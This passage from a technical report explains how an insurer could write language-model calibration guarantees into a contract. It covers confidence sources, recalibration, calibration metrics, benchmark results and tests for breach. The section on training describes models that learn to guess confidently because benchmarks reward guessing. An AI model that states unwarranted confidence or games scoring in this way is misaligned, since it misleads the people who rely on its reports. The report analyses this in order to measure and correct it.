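Finally, a separate model can predict whether an answer is right, after training on past cases with known outcomes. Its inputs might include the question, the answer and any of the signals above. Signals can also be combined without training. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes BSDetector, which combines agreement among samples with the model's assessment of its own answer. BSDetector's developers found that it identified wrong answers from GPT-3 and ChatGPT more accurately than the alternatives.

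| Source of the figure | What the customer can get | Extra cost | What could change unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | A score, if the service returns one | None | The model, or a formula that rescales its scores |
| Token probabilities | Only what the provider chooses to expose | Little or none | The model |
| Stated confidence | A number from almost any language model | A few tokens per answer | The model, or hidden instructions from the provider |
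| Agreement among samples | A share or an entropy that the customer calculates | One more run per sample | The model, or its sampling settings |
| Separate predictor | A model that the customer can build and keep | Labelled cases and upkeep | The main model, which can leave the predictor out of date |

Commercial providers often restrict access to token probabilities, according to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Customers without this access have to rely on the model's stated confidence, repeated samples or a predictor of their own.

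A fixed model snapshot rules out many of the unseen changes, especially if the contract also fixes the hidden instructions and sampling settings. The insurer can check for the rest by sending the same few hundred old claims every week and comparing the reported confidences. A sudden shift would suggest that something had changed, even if the insurer didn't know the right answers.

### Recalibration after training

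If a model's confidences are consistently too high or too low, a small correction can fix them without retraining the model. The best-known method is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* popularised in 2017. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards an even split. With two labels and *T* = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, and 80% becomes 67%. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

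An engineer chooses *T* by searching for the value that gives the best score on cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training. Platt scaling is similar but fits two numbers, a slope and an offset. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a staircase that can take any shape as long as it never goes down. Suppose a model is right on 72% of claims marked 70%, 68% of those marked 80%, and 85% of those marked 90%, with equal numbers in each group. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them, and the corrected confidences are 70%, 70% and 85%. This flexibility requires more data, because with few cases the staircase follows chance variation.

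All of this costs little because the computation takes seconds and doesn't change the model. Either party can do it, and it works on stated confidences and sample counts as well as on classifier scores. The main expense is the labels. At $30 a review, 1,000 labels would cost the insurer $30,000. The insurer already pays for thousands of reviews a month, but only of low-confidence claims, so it would have to add a random sample of the claims it now accepts without review.

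Recalibration cannot add information that the original confidences lack. The misleading model from the earlier example was right on 80% of claims at both of its confidence levels. Isotonic regression would relabel both levels as 80%, which turns the model into the flat model. The insurer would stop accepting bad decisions, but it would be no better off than without a model.

### Why training can make models overconfident

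Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. The usual penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Like the Brier score, this penalty is a proper scoring rule.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that a well-trained model should be calibrated in one limited sense. If the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability had too high a combined probability, scaling it down would reduce the penalty, so training should leave little of this error. This is a weaker property than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold. But it fits OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model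 learns from rewards.

Some of those rewards come from human preferences. People compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If they prefer assured answers, the model learns to sound assured whether or not it is right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this among the causes of overconfidence, along with fine-tuning that sharpens the model's probabilities. But preference training may not harm every source of confidence equally. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites work in which preference-trained models stated confidences that were more reliable than their token probabilities.

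Right-or-wrong grading adds to this effect. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who tune a model for such tests therefore train it to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

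Their remedy is to put an explicit confidence target in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right one earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. For a model with probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9.

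The insurer's costs fit this formula exactly. Accepting a decision saves a $30 review, but a wrong decision costs $200, for a net loss of $170. The ratio of that loss to the $30 saving is about 5.67, which equals 0.85/0.15, the penalty for the insurer's 85% threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties based on real harm are impractical for a general benchmark because applications differ. A contract covers one application, so its parties can calculate the penalty.

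Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above a target and declines otherwise. An auditor can check for this by varying the target and counting right and wrong answers, without collecting confidence figures. However, the approach treats all errors as equally bad, and a customer with several thresholds would have to ask each question several times.

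Developers can also reward honest confidence during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from MIT, found that rewarding only correctness often made calibration worse. It proposes having the model give a numerical confidence with its answer, and combining correctness with a Brier score in the reward. A wrong answer given with high confidence then earns less reward than a wrong answer given with low confidence. Models trained this way improved in both accuracy and calibration.

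### Calibration figures for recent models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on about 6,300 questions in six sets. They registered their plan in advance, which limits picking favourable results. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

Question difficulty strongly affected calibration, which the average does not show. Most of the models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions but overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test. To isolate the effect of difficulty, the researchers built a question set called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model must predict the age at death and state the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply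 the true probability. For the one-year margin, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, when the true figure was 9.6%.

The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037 against 0.150, although their predictions were barely more accurate (54.2% against 52.8%). GPT-4o stated its confidence only in round numbers, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro used round numbers 18% of the time. If a contract divided confidence into narrow bands, most of the bands would be empty for a model like GPT-4o.

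ConfidenceBench covers slightly newer models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and put them to 15 models three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recall of specific words from books, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

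Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a person would get by guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. This does not prove that all five were miscalibrated, because a model that is right on 60% of the questions and states 60% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. But no calibrated model can have an expected score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 shows severe miscalibration.

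The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 may be the most useful to a customer, because calibration varied with the reasoning effort setting. The same base model scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort, so a provider that lowered the setting to save money could worsen calibration without changing the model. Newer releases are not always better calibrated, since Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation.

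Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies. The figures support testing each version on the customer's own cases, but they don't show what target a model from late 2026 could meet.

### Guessing rates on AA-Omniscience

More recent figures on how often models guess come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test has 3,000 open questions, which each model answers once without tools. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

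In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, and GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

These rates measure willingness to answer, and the test records no confidence figures. Suppose two models each answer all 1,000 questions and get 600 right. One reports 60% confidence every time and the other reports 99%. Both have a hallucination rate of 100%, but the first has an ECE of zero and the second an ECE of 0.39. A model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. The insurer needs to know how often a decision marked 90% is right, but the hallucination rate is calculated only over questions the model failed to answer correctly, and nobody can identify those in advance.

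A model with a low rate of wrong answers may also give fewer right ones. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and about 2% wrongly, while Opus 5.5's published scores imply about 65% right and 17% wrong. The test's net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 50%. Argon scores 46 on that measure and Opus 5.5 scores 48. With the insurer's penalty of 5.67 points, Argon would score about 36 and Opus 5.5 about −33. That comparison may be unfair to Opus 5.5, which might have declined to answer more often if the instructions had stated the higher penalty.

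The guessing rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon in September, on a version of the test that still included questions too easy to separate leading models. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed between versions, from 51% to 50%. A contract that set a guessing rate would have to name the exact version of the test, and the customer would learn little from that rate about how often the model guesses on insurance claims.

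### Long documents and agent tasks

The meaning of "90% confident" is fairly clear for a yes-or-no decision, but not for a long document. Suppose a model writes a claims report with 40 factual statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that the whole report is free of errors is only 67%, so either figure could be correct, depending on whether it refers to one statement or the whole report. Kalai and colleagues treat an open-ended answer as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they note that it would be natural to count the falsehoods. A customer might care only about falsehoods that would change the payment.

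The question of what counts as success also arises for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Artificial Analysis runs an office automation benchmark that gives no credit for a completed task if the agent broke a rule along the way. Its version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to work that meets every listed criterion but includes a material hallucination. An agent could be calibrated about finishing its tasks but badly overconfident about finishing them without breaking a rule or including a material hallucination.

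Whether a model resolves a mathematical conjecture is an unusually clear outcome to predict. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, so a randomly chosen success had a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model could rank problems by its chance of success to some extent, but AUROC does not measure calibration, because halving every stated probability would leave it unchanged.

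If the insurer used an agent to settle claims, its contract could define success as paying the right person an amount within $50 of what a named reviewer would approve, without sending personal data outside the company. The contract would also have to specify when the agent reports its confidence, because a figure given before the agent opens the file is a forecast about a type of claim, while one given at the end can reflect missing documents and failed steps.

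## Choosing the metric to write into the contract

Once the parties have agreed what the confidence figure refers to and what counts as a right answer, they need a formula that turns a month of confidence figures and graded answers into a single number. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the obvious candidate because researchers already use it and a clause such as "ECE of at most 0.05" is short. But researchers mostly use ECE to compare models, whereas the parties need to check whether one model meets a threshold, so a flaw that hardly affects a ranking can decide who pays.

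### Weaknesses of ECE

ECE depends on where the parties draw the confidence bands. Suppose the insurer's model marks 5,000 claims at 82% and gets 88% of them right, and marks another 5,000 at 88% and gets 82% right. With one band from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is zero. With bands five points wide, ECE is 0.06. With its 85% threshold, the insurer would accept the less reliable half and review the more reliable half. That would cost $330,000, $30,000 more than reviewing everything.

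*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that one decision model's published confidences had an ECE of 0.133 with five equal-width bands, 0.149 with fifteen and 0.156 with twenty. Under a limit of 0.15, the provider would owe money only if the contract specified twenty bands. The published confidences did worse than two recalibrated versions under every banding rule, but *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which the number of bands could change which of two models looked better calibrated.

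ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. It averages absolute gaps, so a chance excess of right answers in one band can't cancel a chance shortage in another. For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to 90%, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.008 if 1,000 cases are in a single band, and about 0.024 if the parties divide them into ten bands of 100. In simulations with realistic confidences, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that this upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bands containing equal numbers of cases reduced it.

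The bias that inflates measured calibration error shrinks as the number of cases grows, so the same model could miss its target in a month with few cases and meet it in a month with many. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes fitting the relationship between confidence and accuracy on some cases and measuring the error on others. A poor fit can then only lower the expected estimate, so the customer bears the risk of mismeasurement instead of the provider.

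Finally, ECE can change sharply when predictions barely change. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, adapted here to claims, half of all claims are payable and a model gives each one a 50% chance of being payable, so its ECE is zero. If the model changes to 50.1% for the payable claims and 49.9% for the others, ECE rises to 0.499, because every claim in the first group was payable and none in the second. Sorting predictions into bands doesn't help much. An odd number of equal bands puts both groups in the middle band and gives an ECE of zero, while an even number puts a boundary between them and gives about 0.5.

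Such cases may be rare in ordinary data. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) compared banded ECE with a continuous version on image classifiers and found that the two stayed close. This is less reassuring in a contract, because the provider controls how its model rounds confidences and has money at stake.

### Smooth calibration and distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues asked what a calibration measure should be trying to approximate. Their answer is the distance from calibration, the smallest average change to a model's probabilities that would make it perfectly calibrated:

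$$\mathrm{dCE}(f) = \inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - g(x)|$$

In the example above, the distance is 0.001, because moving every claim back to 50% would make the model calibrated. However, a log of confidences and outcomes isn't enough to calculate this distance exactly, because the nearest calibrated model might assign different confidences to two claims that the original model gave the same confidence.

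Smooth calibration error, an older measure, needs only the log:

$$\mathrm{smCE} = \sup_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,w(p)\,(y-p)\,]$$

Here *p* and *y* are the stated probability and the outcome, as in the Brier score, and *w* is a weight between −1 and 1 that can't change by more than *p* does. Without that restriction, the formula would give ECE, which can assign a weight of −1 at 49.9% and +1 at 50.1%. Smooth calibration has to weight the two almost equally, so it gives about 0.0005. Błasiok and colleagues proved that smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of the lowest distance from calibration consistent with the log.

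They also suggest a simpler fix for anyone who wants to keep bands, which is to add the band width to the measured ECE. If the bands are 0.05 wide and the measured ECE is 0.02, the total is 0.07, and the distance from calibration can't be larger than that, apart from sampling error. But the contract's limit then has to be well above 0.05, which might be too loose to be useful.

Neither measure protects a customer who acts on a sharp threshold. Suppose a model is right on 85% of claims, and states 84.9% confidence whenever it is right and 85.1% whenever it is wrong. Its distance from calibration is at most 0.001, an excellent result. Yet the insurer would accept all 1,500 wrong decisions and review all 8,500 right ones, at a cost of $555,000. This example is adapted from Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* They call a metric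 testable if it can be estimated reliably from a finite sample, and actionable if a good result guarantees good decisions. Distance from calibration is testable but not actionable.

### Measures based on the customer's decisions

ECE is actionable because it limits how much a customer could save by reinterpreting the confidences. Rossellini and colleagues show that this saving can never exceed the ECE when the losses from the two kinds of mistake are scaled to add up to 1. Compared with knowing the truth, the insurer loses $170 when it accepts a wrong decision and $30 when it reviews a right one, so one unit on their scale is $200. An ECE of 0.05 therefore caps the insurer's avoidable loss at $10 a claim, or $100,000 a month.

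This guarantee applies to ECE calculated separately at each stated value, without bands. Rossellini and colleagues prove that no one can test that version reliably if confidence varies continuously. It becomes testable when the model uses a limited set of values, which a contract can require. For example, the provider might have to report only 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% or 99%. The parties then have no bands to argue about, and a confidence can't shift from 49.9% to 50.1%.

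Language models may lose little from a coarser scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that when six models were asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, they used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. On a scale from 0 to 20, their confidences were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers, relative to their accuracy. The insurer should also base its decisions on the value on the agreed scale. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show that banded ECE protects a customer who rounds confidence to the same bands before acting.

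If the provider insists on continuous confidences, cutoff calibration error is an option. Rossellini and colleagues define it as the largest net gap between confidence and outcome over any range of confidences, counting each case equally:

$$\sup_{I}\ \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[(y-p)\,\mathbf{1}\{p \in I\}]\,\bigr|$$

It is testable, and it protects customers compared with any rule that accepts more readily as confidence rises, such as the insurer's. Bairaktari and colleagues offer a newer measure that has a broader guarantee and can be estimated almost as accurately. An independent expert could calculate it, but explaining it to a judge would be harder because its definition involves random rounding and a self-adjusting number of bands.

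U-calibration gives a weaker guarantee. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers forecasts made without knowing how people will use them. A user's regret is how much worse they do by acting on the forecasts than they would have done by acting on the average rate every time. U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user whose gains and losses stay within fixed limits. If this error is low, no customer within those limits does much worse by trusting the confidences than by ignoring them.

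If the insurer had ignored the earlier misleading model's confidences, it would have reviewed every claim and saved $60,000, so its regret was $6 a claim. A contract with a known customer can use this figure instead of the worst case over all users. But the earlier flat model causes no regret, so a provider could meet that term with a model that is no use to the customer. U-calibration can also reward a forecaster for exaggerating its uncertainty, as Qiao and Zhao (2025) show in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*.

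A good Brier score does not guarantee low regret. For example, a model could mark 5,000 claims at 95% and get 82% of them right, and mark another 5,000 at 50% and get half right. Its Brier score would be 0.207, better than the 0.224 it would get by stating its average accuracy of 66% for every claim. The insurer would still pay $330,000, because it would accept 5,000 decisions it should have reviewed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single bounded scoring rule can exclude such cases for every customer.

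### Three models that are right 90% of the time

A calibration measure alone can favour the wrong model. In this invented example, three models each process 10,000 claims and get 9,000 right.

| Model | First half: stated / right | Second half: stated / right | ECE | Brier score | Insurer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 0 | 0.0900 | $200,000 |
| B | 99% / 99% | 81% / 81% | 0 | 0.0819 | $160,000 |
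| C | 98% / 100% | 80% / 80% | 0.01 | 0.0802 | $150,000 |

A clause requiring an ECE of zero would accept A, which costs the insurer the most, and reject C, which costs it the least. C's only fault is modesty about 5,000 decisions that were all correct. The Brier score puts the models in the right order, and one can see why by splitting it into three parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy did in 1973:

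$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

Here *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of cases with stated confidence *p<sub>k</sub>*, *o<sub>k</sub>* is the share of those cases that were right, and *ō* is the overall share. The first sum is calibration error, with each gap squared. The second is resolution, which measures how far each group's accuracy is from the average. Resolution is the useful part of sharpness. B and C are equally sharp, since both state confidences 18 points apart, but the groups that C separates differ by 20 points in accuracy. The last term is the uncertainty that remains if one knows only the average, and no change to the confidences can lower it.

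All three models have an uncertainty term of 0.09. A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.09. B also has no calibration error, but its resolution of 0.0081 lowers its score to 0.0819. C's underconfidence adds 0.0002 and its resolution subtracts 0.0100, so its score is 0.0802.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in real data. They compared sources of confidence for small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 and a Brier score of 0.171. Agreement among repeated samples had a worse ECE, 0.070, but a better Brier score, 0.147, because its resolution was twice as high. The ECE of stated confidence was low because its values stayed near the average accuracy.

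But the Brier score would be a poor contract term on its own, because its uncertainty term changes with the difficulty of the claims. If A's accuracy fell to 80% and it lowered its confidence to match, its score would rise from 0.09 to 0.16 and exceed a limit of 0.10. A badly calibrated model can also have a low score. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, about 0.42, but almost its best Brier score outside English, because it gave low confidence to answers that were mostly wrong.

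A contract can avoid both problems by using two metrics. One limits calibration error, for example to an ECE of 0.02 on the agreed scale of values. The other requires the Brier score to be some percentage lower than it would be if the system stated that month's average accuracy as its confidence every time. A's improvement is 0%, B's is 9% and C's is about 11%. Requiring a 5% improvement would therefore exclude A but still allow C, despite its small calibration error.

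### Accuracy above a threshold

A customer with one threshold could skip general measures and write a clause about the decisions it plans to accept: "Of the decisions marked 85% or higher in a calendar month, at least 95% shall be right." A would fail with 90%, and B and C would pass with 99% and 100%. The clause needs no bands or squared errors, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

Such a clause would catch overconfidence, a common fault. Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of 95 more often than any other value, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

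The clause also needs to set a minimum share of claims above the threshold, or the provider could mark ten easy claims at 99% and everything else at 50%. For the insurer, that minimum might be 40%. Averaging accuracy over all claims above the threshold can also hide costly errors. If 3,000 claims marked at 86% are right 80% of the time and 3,000 marked at 99% are all correct, the combined accuracy of 90% looks acceptable, but errors in the first group cost the insurer $120,000, while reviewing that group would have cost $90,000.

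The threshold is also specific to one customer at one time. If the cost of a review rises from $30 to $40, the insurer's threshold drops to 80% and the clause no longer covers all the decisions the insurer accepts. A provider with a hundred customers might prefer to promise them all a low ECE rather than negotiate a hundred thresholds.

### Coverage of prediction sets

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The set is guaranteed to include the right answer at a chosen rate, even if the underlying model is bad.

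Suppose the insurer's model chooses between paying in full, paying in part and refusing, and the parties want 90% coverage. They take 999 closed claims that the provider did not use in training. For each claim, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. They then find the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set for each new claim contains every answer with a probability of at least 20%. A claim with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% gets a set of two answers, and a claim with 95%, 4% and 1% gets a set of one.

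In general, with *n* reference claims and a permitted miss rate of α, the cutoff is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, and

$$P(\text{right answer in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the claims carries no information. If the new claim was equally likely to occupy any position among the 1,000, its score has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. A hailstorm or a new policy type breaks this assumption, and some methods adjust the cutoff as outcomes arrive.

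The probability is an average over both possible reference sets and new claims. With a particular reference set of 999, the true coverage will typically be within about a point of 90%, so a contract should allow some margin. The contract also needs to limit how many answers a prediction set can list, because a set that lists all three is never wrong.

A more serious problem for the insurer is that coverage is an average over all claims, but the insurer would automate only those with a single answer. Half the claims might get one answer that is right 82% of the time, and the other half two answers that include the right one 98% of the time. Coverage would be 90% as promised, but accuracy on the single answers would be below the insurer's 85% threshold. Coverage therefore suits a customer whose staff review every case and want a reliable shortlist. The insurer would have to require a separate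 accuracy rate for single answers.

### Calibration within named subgroups

Averages can also hide differences between kinds of claims. Suppose 6,000 decisions are marked 90%, of which 4,500 are on motor claims and 1,500 are on flood claims. If 94% of the motor decisions and 78% of the flood decisions are right, exactly 90% are right overall. But the insurer loses $66,000 to errors on the flood claims, when it could have reviewed them all for $45,000.

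Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration within every group in a chosen collection. For each group *G* and each stated probability *p*,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \mid f(x) = p,\ x \in G\,] = p$$

Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 as a fairness condition. It requires calibration within every group in a collection, which in their version can contain a vast number of overlapping groups. A contract would do better to list a few groups that both sides can identify from the claim file, such as those defined by type of claim, region or size of loss. The provider could then not offset overconfidence on flood claims with underconfidence on car claims.

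Testing calibration separately for each group requires more data. Six types of claim and five confidence levels make 30 comparisons, some with only a handful of cases a month, so the contract might test small groups over a year. Separate testing also doesn't protect any group that the contract fails to name.

### The metrics compared

The simplest workable term for the insurer combines accuracy above its threshold, a minimum volume and separate results for its main types of claim. If the insurer expects its costs to change, or uses the confidences for several purposes, it would do better with ECE on a fixed scale and a required improvement in Brier score.

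| Metric | What it promises | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Small average gap between confidence and accuracy, which limits avoidable losses | A fixed scale of confidence values, or agreed bands | Depends on the bands, is too high in small samples, and accepts uninformative models |
| Smooth calibration error | Small changes to the confidences would make the model calibrated | The log and an optimisation program | Permits bad decisions near a threshold |
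| Distance from calibration | The same, measured directly | The cases themselves for an exact figure | Permits bad decisions near a threshold, and the log gives only an approximation |
| Cutoff calibration error | Small net gap over every range of confidence | The log | Protects only compared with rules that accept more readily as confidence rises |
| U-calibration | No customer does much worse than by acting on the average rate | The log and limits on customers' gains and losses | Accepts uninformative models and can reward hedging |
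| Brier score | Calibration and resolution in one figure | A baseline that reflects the month's accuracy | Worsens when cases get harder and can conceal poor calibration |
| Accuracy above a threshold | Accepted decisions are right at a stated rate | A threshold and a minimum volume | Averages over everything above the line and suits one customer |
| Conformal coverage | The set contains the right answer at a stated rate | Exchangeable reference cases and a limit on set size | Can be too low for single answers or for particular groups |
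| Multicalibration | Calibration within each named group | Group labels and many more cases | Leaves unnamed groups unprotected |

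## Testing for breach: sample size, false alarms and repeated checks

Whichever metric the parties choose, they will calculate it from a limited number of cases, so chance will affect the result. A test for breach can therefore penalise a provider that kept its promise (a false alarm) or miss one that broke it. Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the parties need more labelled cases.

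### The 90% band with 100 and 400 labels

Suppose the provider promises that decisions marked 90% are right at least 90% of the time. Each month the parties draw a random sample of those decisions and establish the right answer to each. They agree that a provider whose true accuracy is exactly 90% should run at most a 5% risk of a penalty. With *n* labels, the provider is in breach if its share of right answers falls below

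$$0.90 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the sample. A result will fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value by chance about 5% of the time.

The cutoff is 85.1% with 100 labels and 87.5% with 400. If the model's true accuracy has fallen to 85%, the test detects the drop 51% of the time with 100 labels and 92% of the time with 400.

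Those figures rely on the normal approximation, which treats the number of right answers as following a smooth bell curve. The exact binomial calculation is slightly less favourable because the cutoff has to be a whole number. With 100 labels, the provider is in breach at 84 or fewer right answers, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.0% and a detection rate of 43%. With 400 labels, the provider is in breach at 349 or fewer, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.4% and a detection rate of 91%. A contract should state the cutoff as a whole number so that nobody can later dispute which approximation to use.

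No cutoff works well with 100 labels. Raising the cutoff from 84 to 87 right answers would cut the share of missed breaches from 57% to 25% but raise the false-alarm rate from 4% to 20%.

### How many labels a promise needs

The number of labels required depends mainly on the size of the gap the customer wants to detect. For a promised accuracy *p*<sub>0</sub> and a true accuracy *p*<sub>1</sub>, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate needs about

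$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, because the gap is squared in the formula. The table applies the formula to the insurer's 6,000 monthly decisions marked 90%, at $30 a label and $200 an error.

| True accuracy | Labels needed | Cost of labels | Monthly cost of the extra errors |
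|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 360 | $11,000 | $60,000 |
| 88% | 2,070 | $62,000 | $24,000 |
| 89% | 8,000 | $240,000 | $12,000 |

Checking for a one-point gap every month would make no sense, because the labels would cost twenty times as much as the errors. A two-point gap is worth finding if the insurer spreads the labels over six months.

Detecting a proportional change in the error rate also takes more labels when errors are rarer. A customer needs about 100 labels to detect a doubling if the promised error rate is 10%, 1,200 if it is 1%, and 12,000 if it is 0.1%. Few customers could afford the labels needed to check a promise of 99.9% accuracy.

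Testing each type of claim and confidence level separately also makes a false alarm more likely. If the insurer ran 30 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a fully compliant provider would have a 79% chance of failing at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Finding a five-point gap in a 90% band then requires about 720 labels instead of 360, so 30 such tests would require more than 21,000.

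ECE is harder still to test if confidence can take any value. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves that with *m* labels and an error rate of ε, the error in measuring ECE shrinks only in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

where *L* limits how fast the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the measurement error takes eight times as many labels. With *L* set to 1, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 0.022 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, and at 0.084 on a single MMLU subject with 250 questions. These are rough guides, because the theorem gives a rate and not an exact constant. By the same formula, the insurer could not reliably test an ECE limit of 0.02 in one month even with labels for all 10,000 claims. This is another reason to make the provider use a short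 fixed scale of confidence values, since the measurement error then falls with the square root of the number of labels.

Comparing two models may take fewer labels than testing one against a strict limit. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) repeatedly drew small samples from standard question sets to find how many labels it took to show that a base language model had a lower ECE than its instruction-tuned version. In one case, roughly 750 labels were enough, about 7.7% of a set of 9,741 examples. A customer choosing between an old and a new version of a model faces a similar task.

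### The cost of checking every month

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test, so repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If the insurer runs twelve independent monthly tests, the chance that a compliant provider fails at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. With weekly tests over the same year, the chance is 93%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, describes this as a trap for anyone who monitors a model in use, because any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it.

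Bonferroni's correction also works here, but it makes breaches harder to detect. Limiting the annual false-alarm rate to 5% would require a rate of about 0.4% for each monthly test. With 400 labels, the chance of detecting a fall to 85% in any one month would then drop from 92% to 72%.

An ordinary calibration test isn't valid if a party decides when to run it after seeing some of the results, because the data have then influenced the sample size. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. She can't validly run an ordinary test at that point, but if she waits for the full year, the bias may reverse and the two halves may cancel out. An insurer would face the same choice after a bad March if its contract set the test for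 December.

### Betting against the provider

E-values solve this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The insurer starts with an imaginary dollar and repeatedly bets that the provider is overconfident. The odds are fair if the provider's stated probabilities are correct, so the insurer can expect to profit only if they are wrong.

Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give a simple form for each bet. For a stated probability *P* and an outcome *Y*, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong, the insurer's capital is multiplied by

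$$E = 1 + \lambda(P - Y)$$

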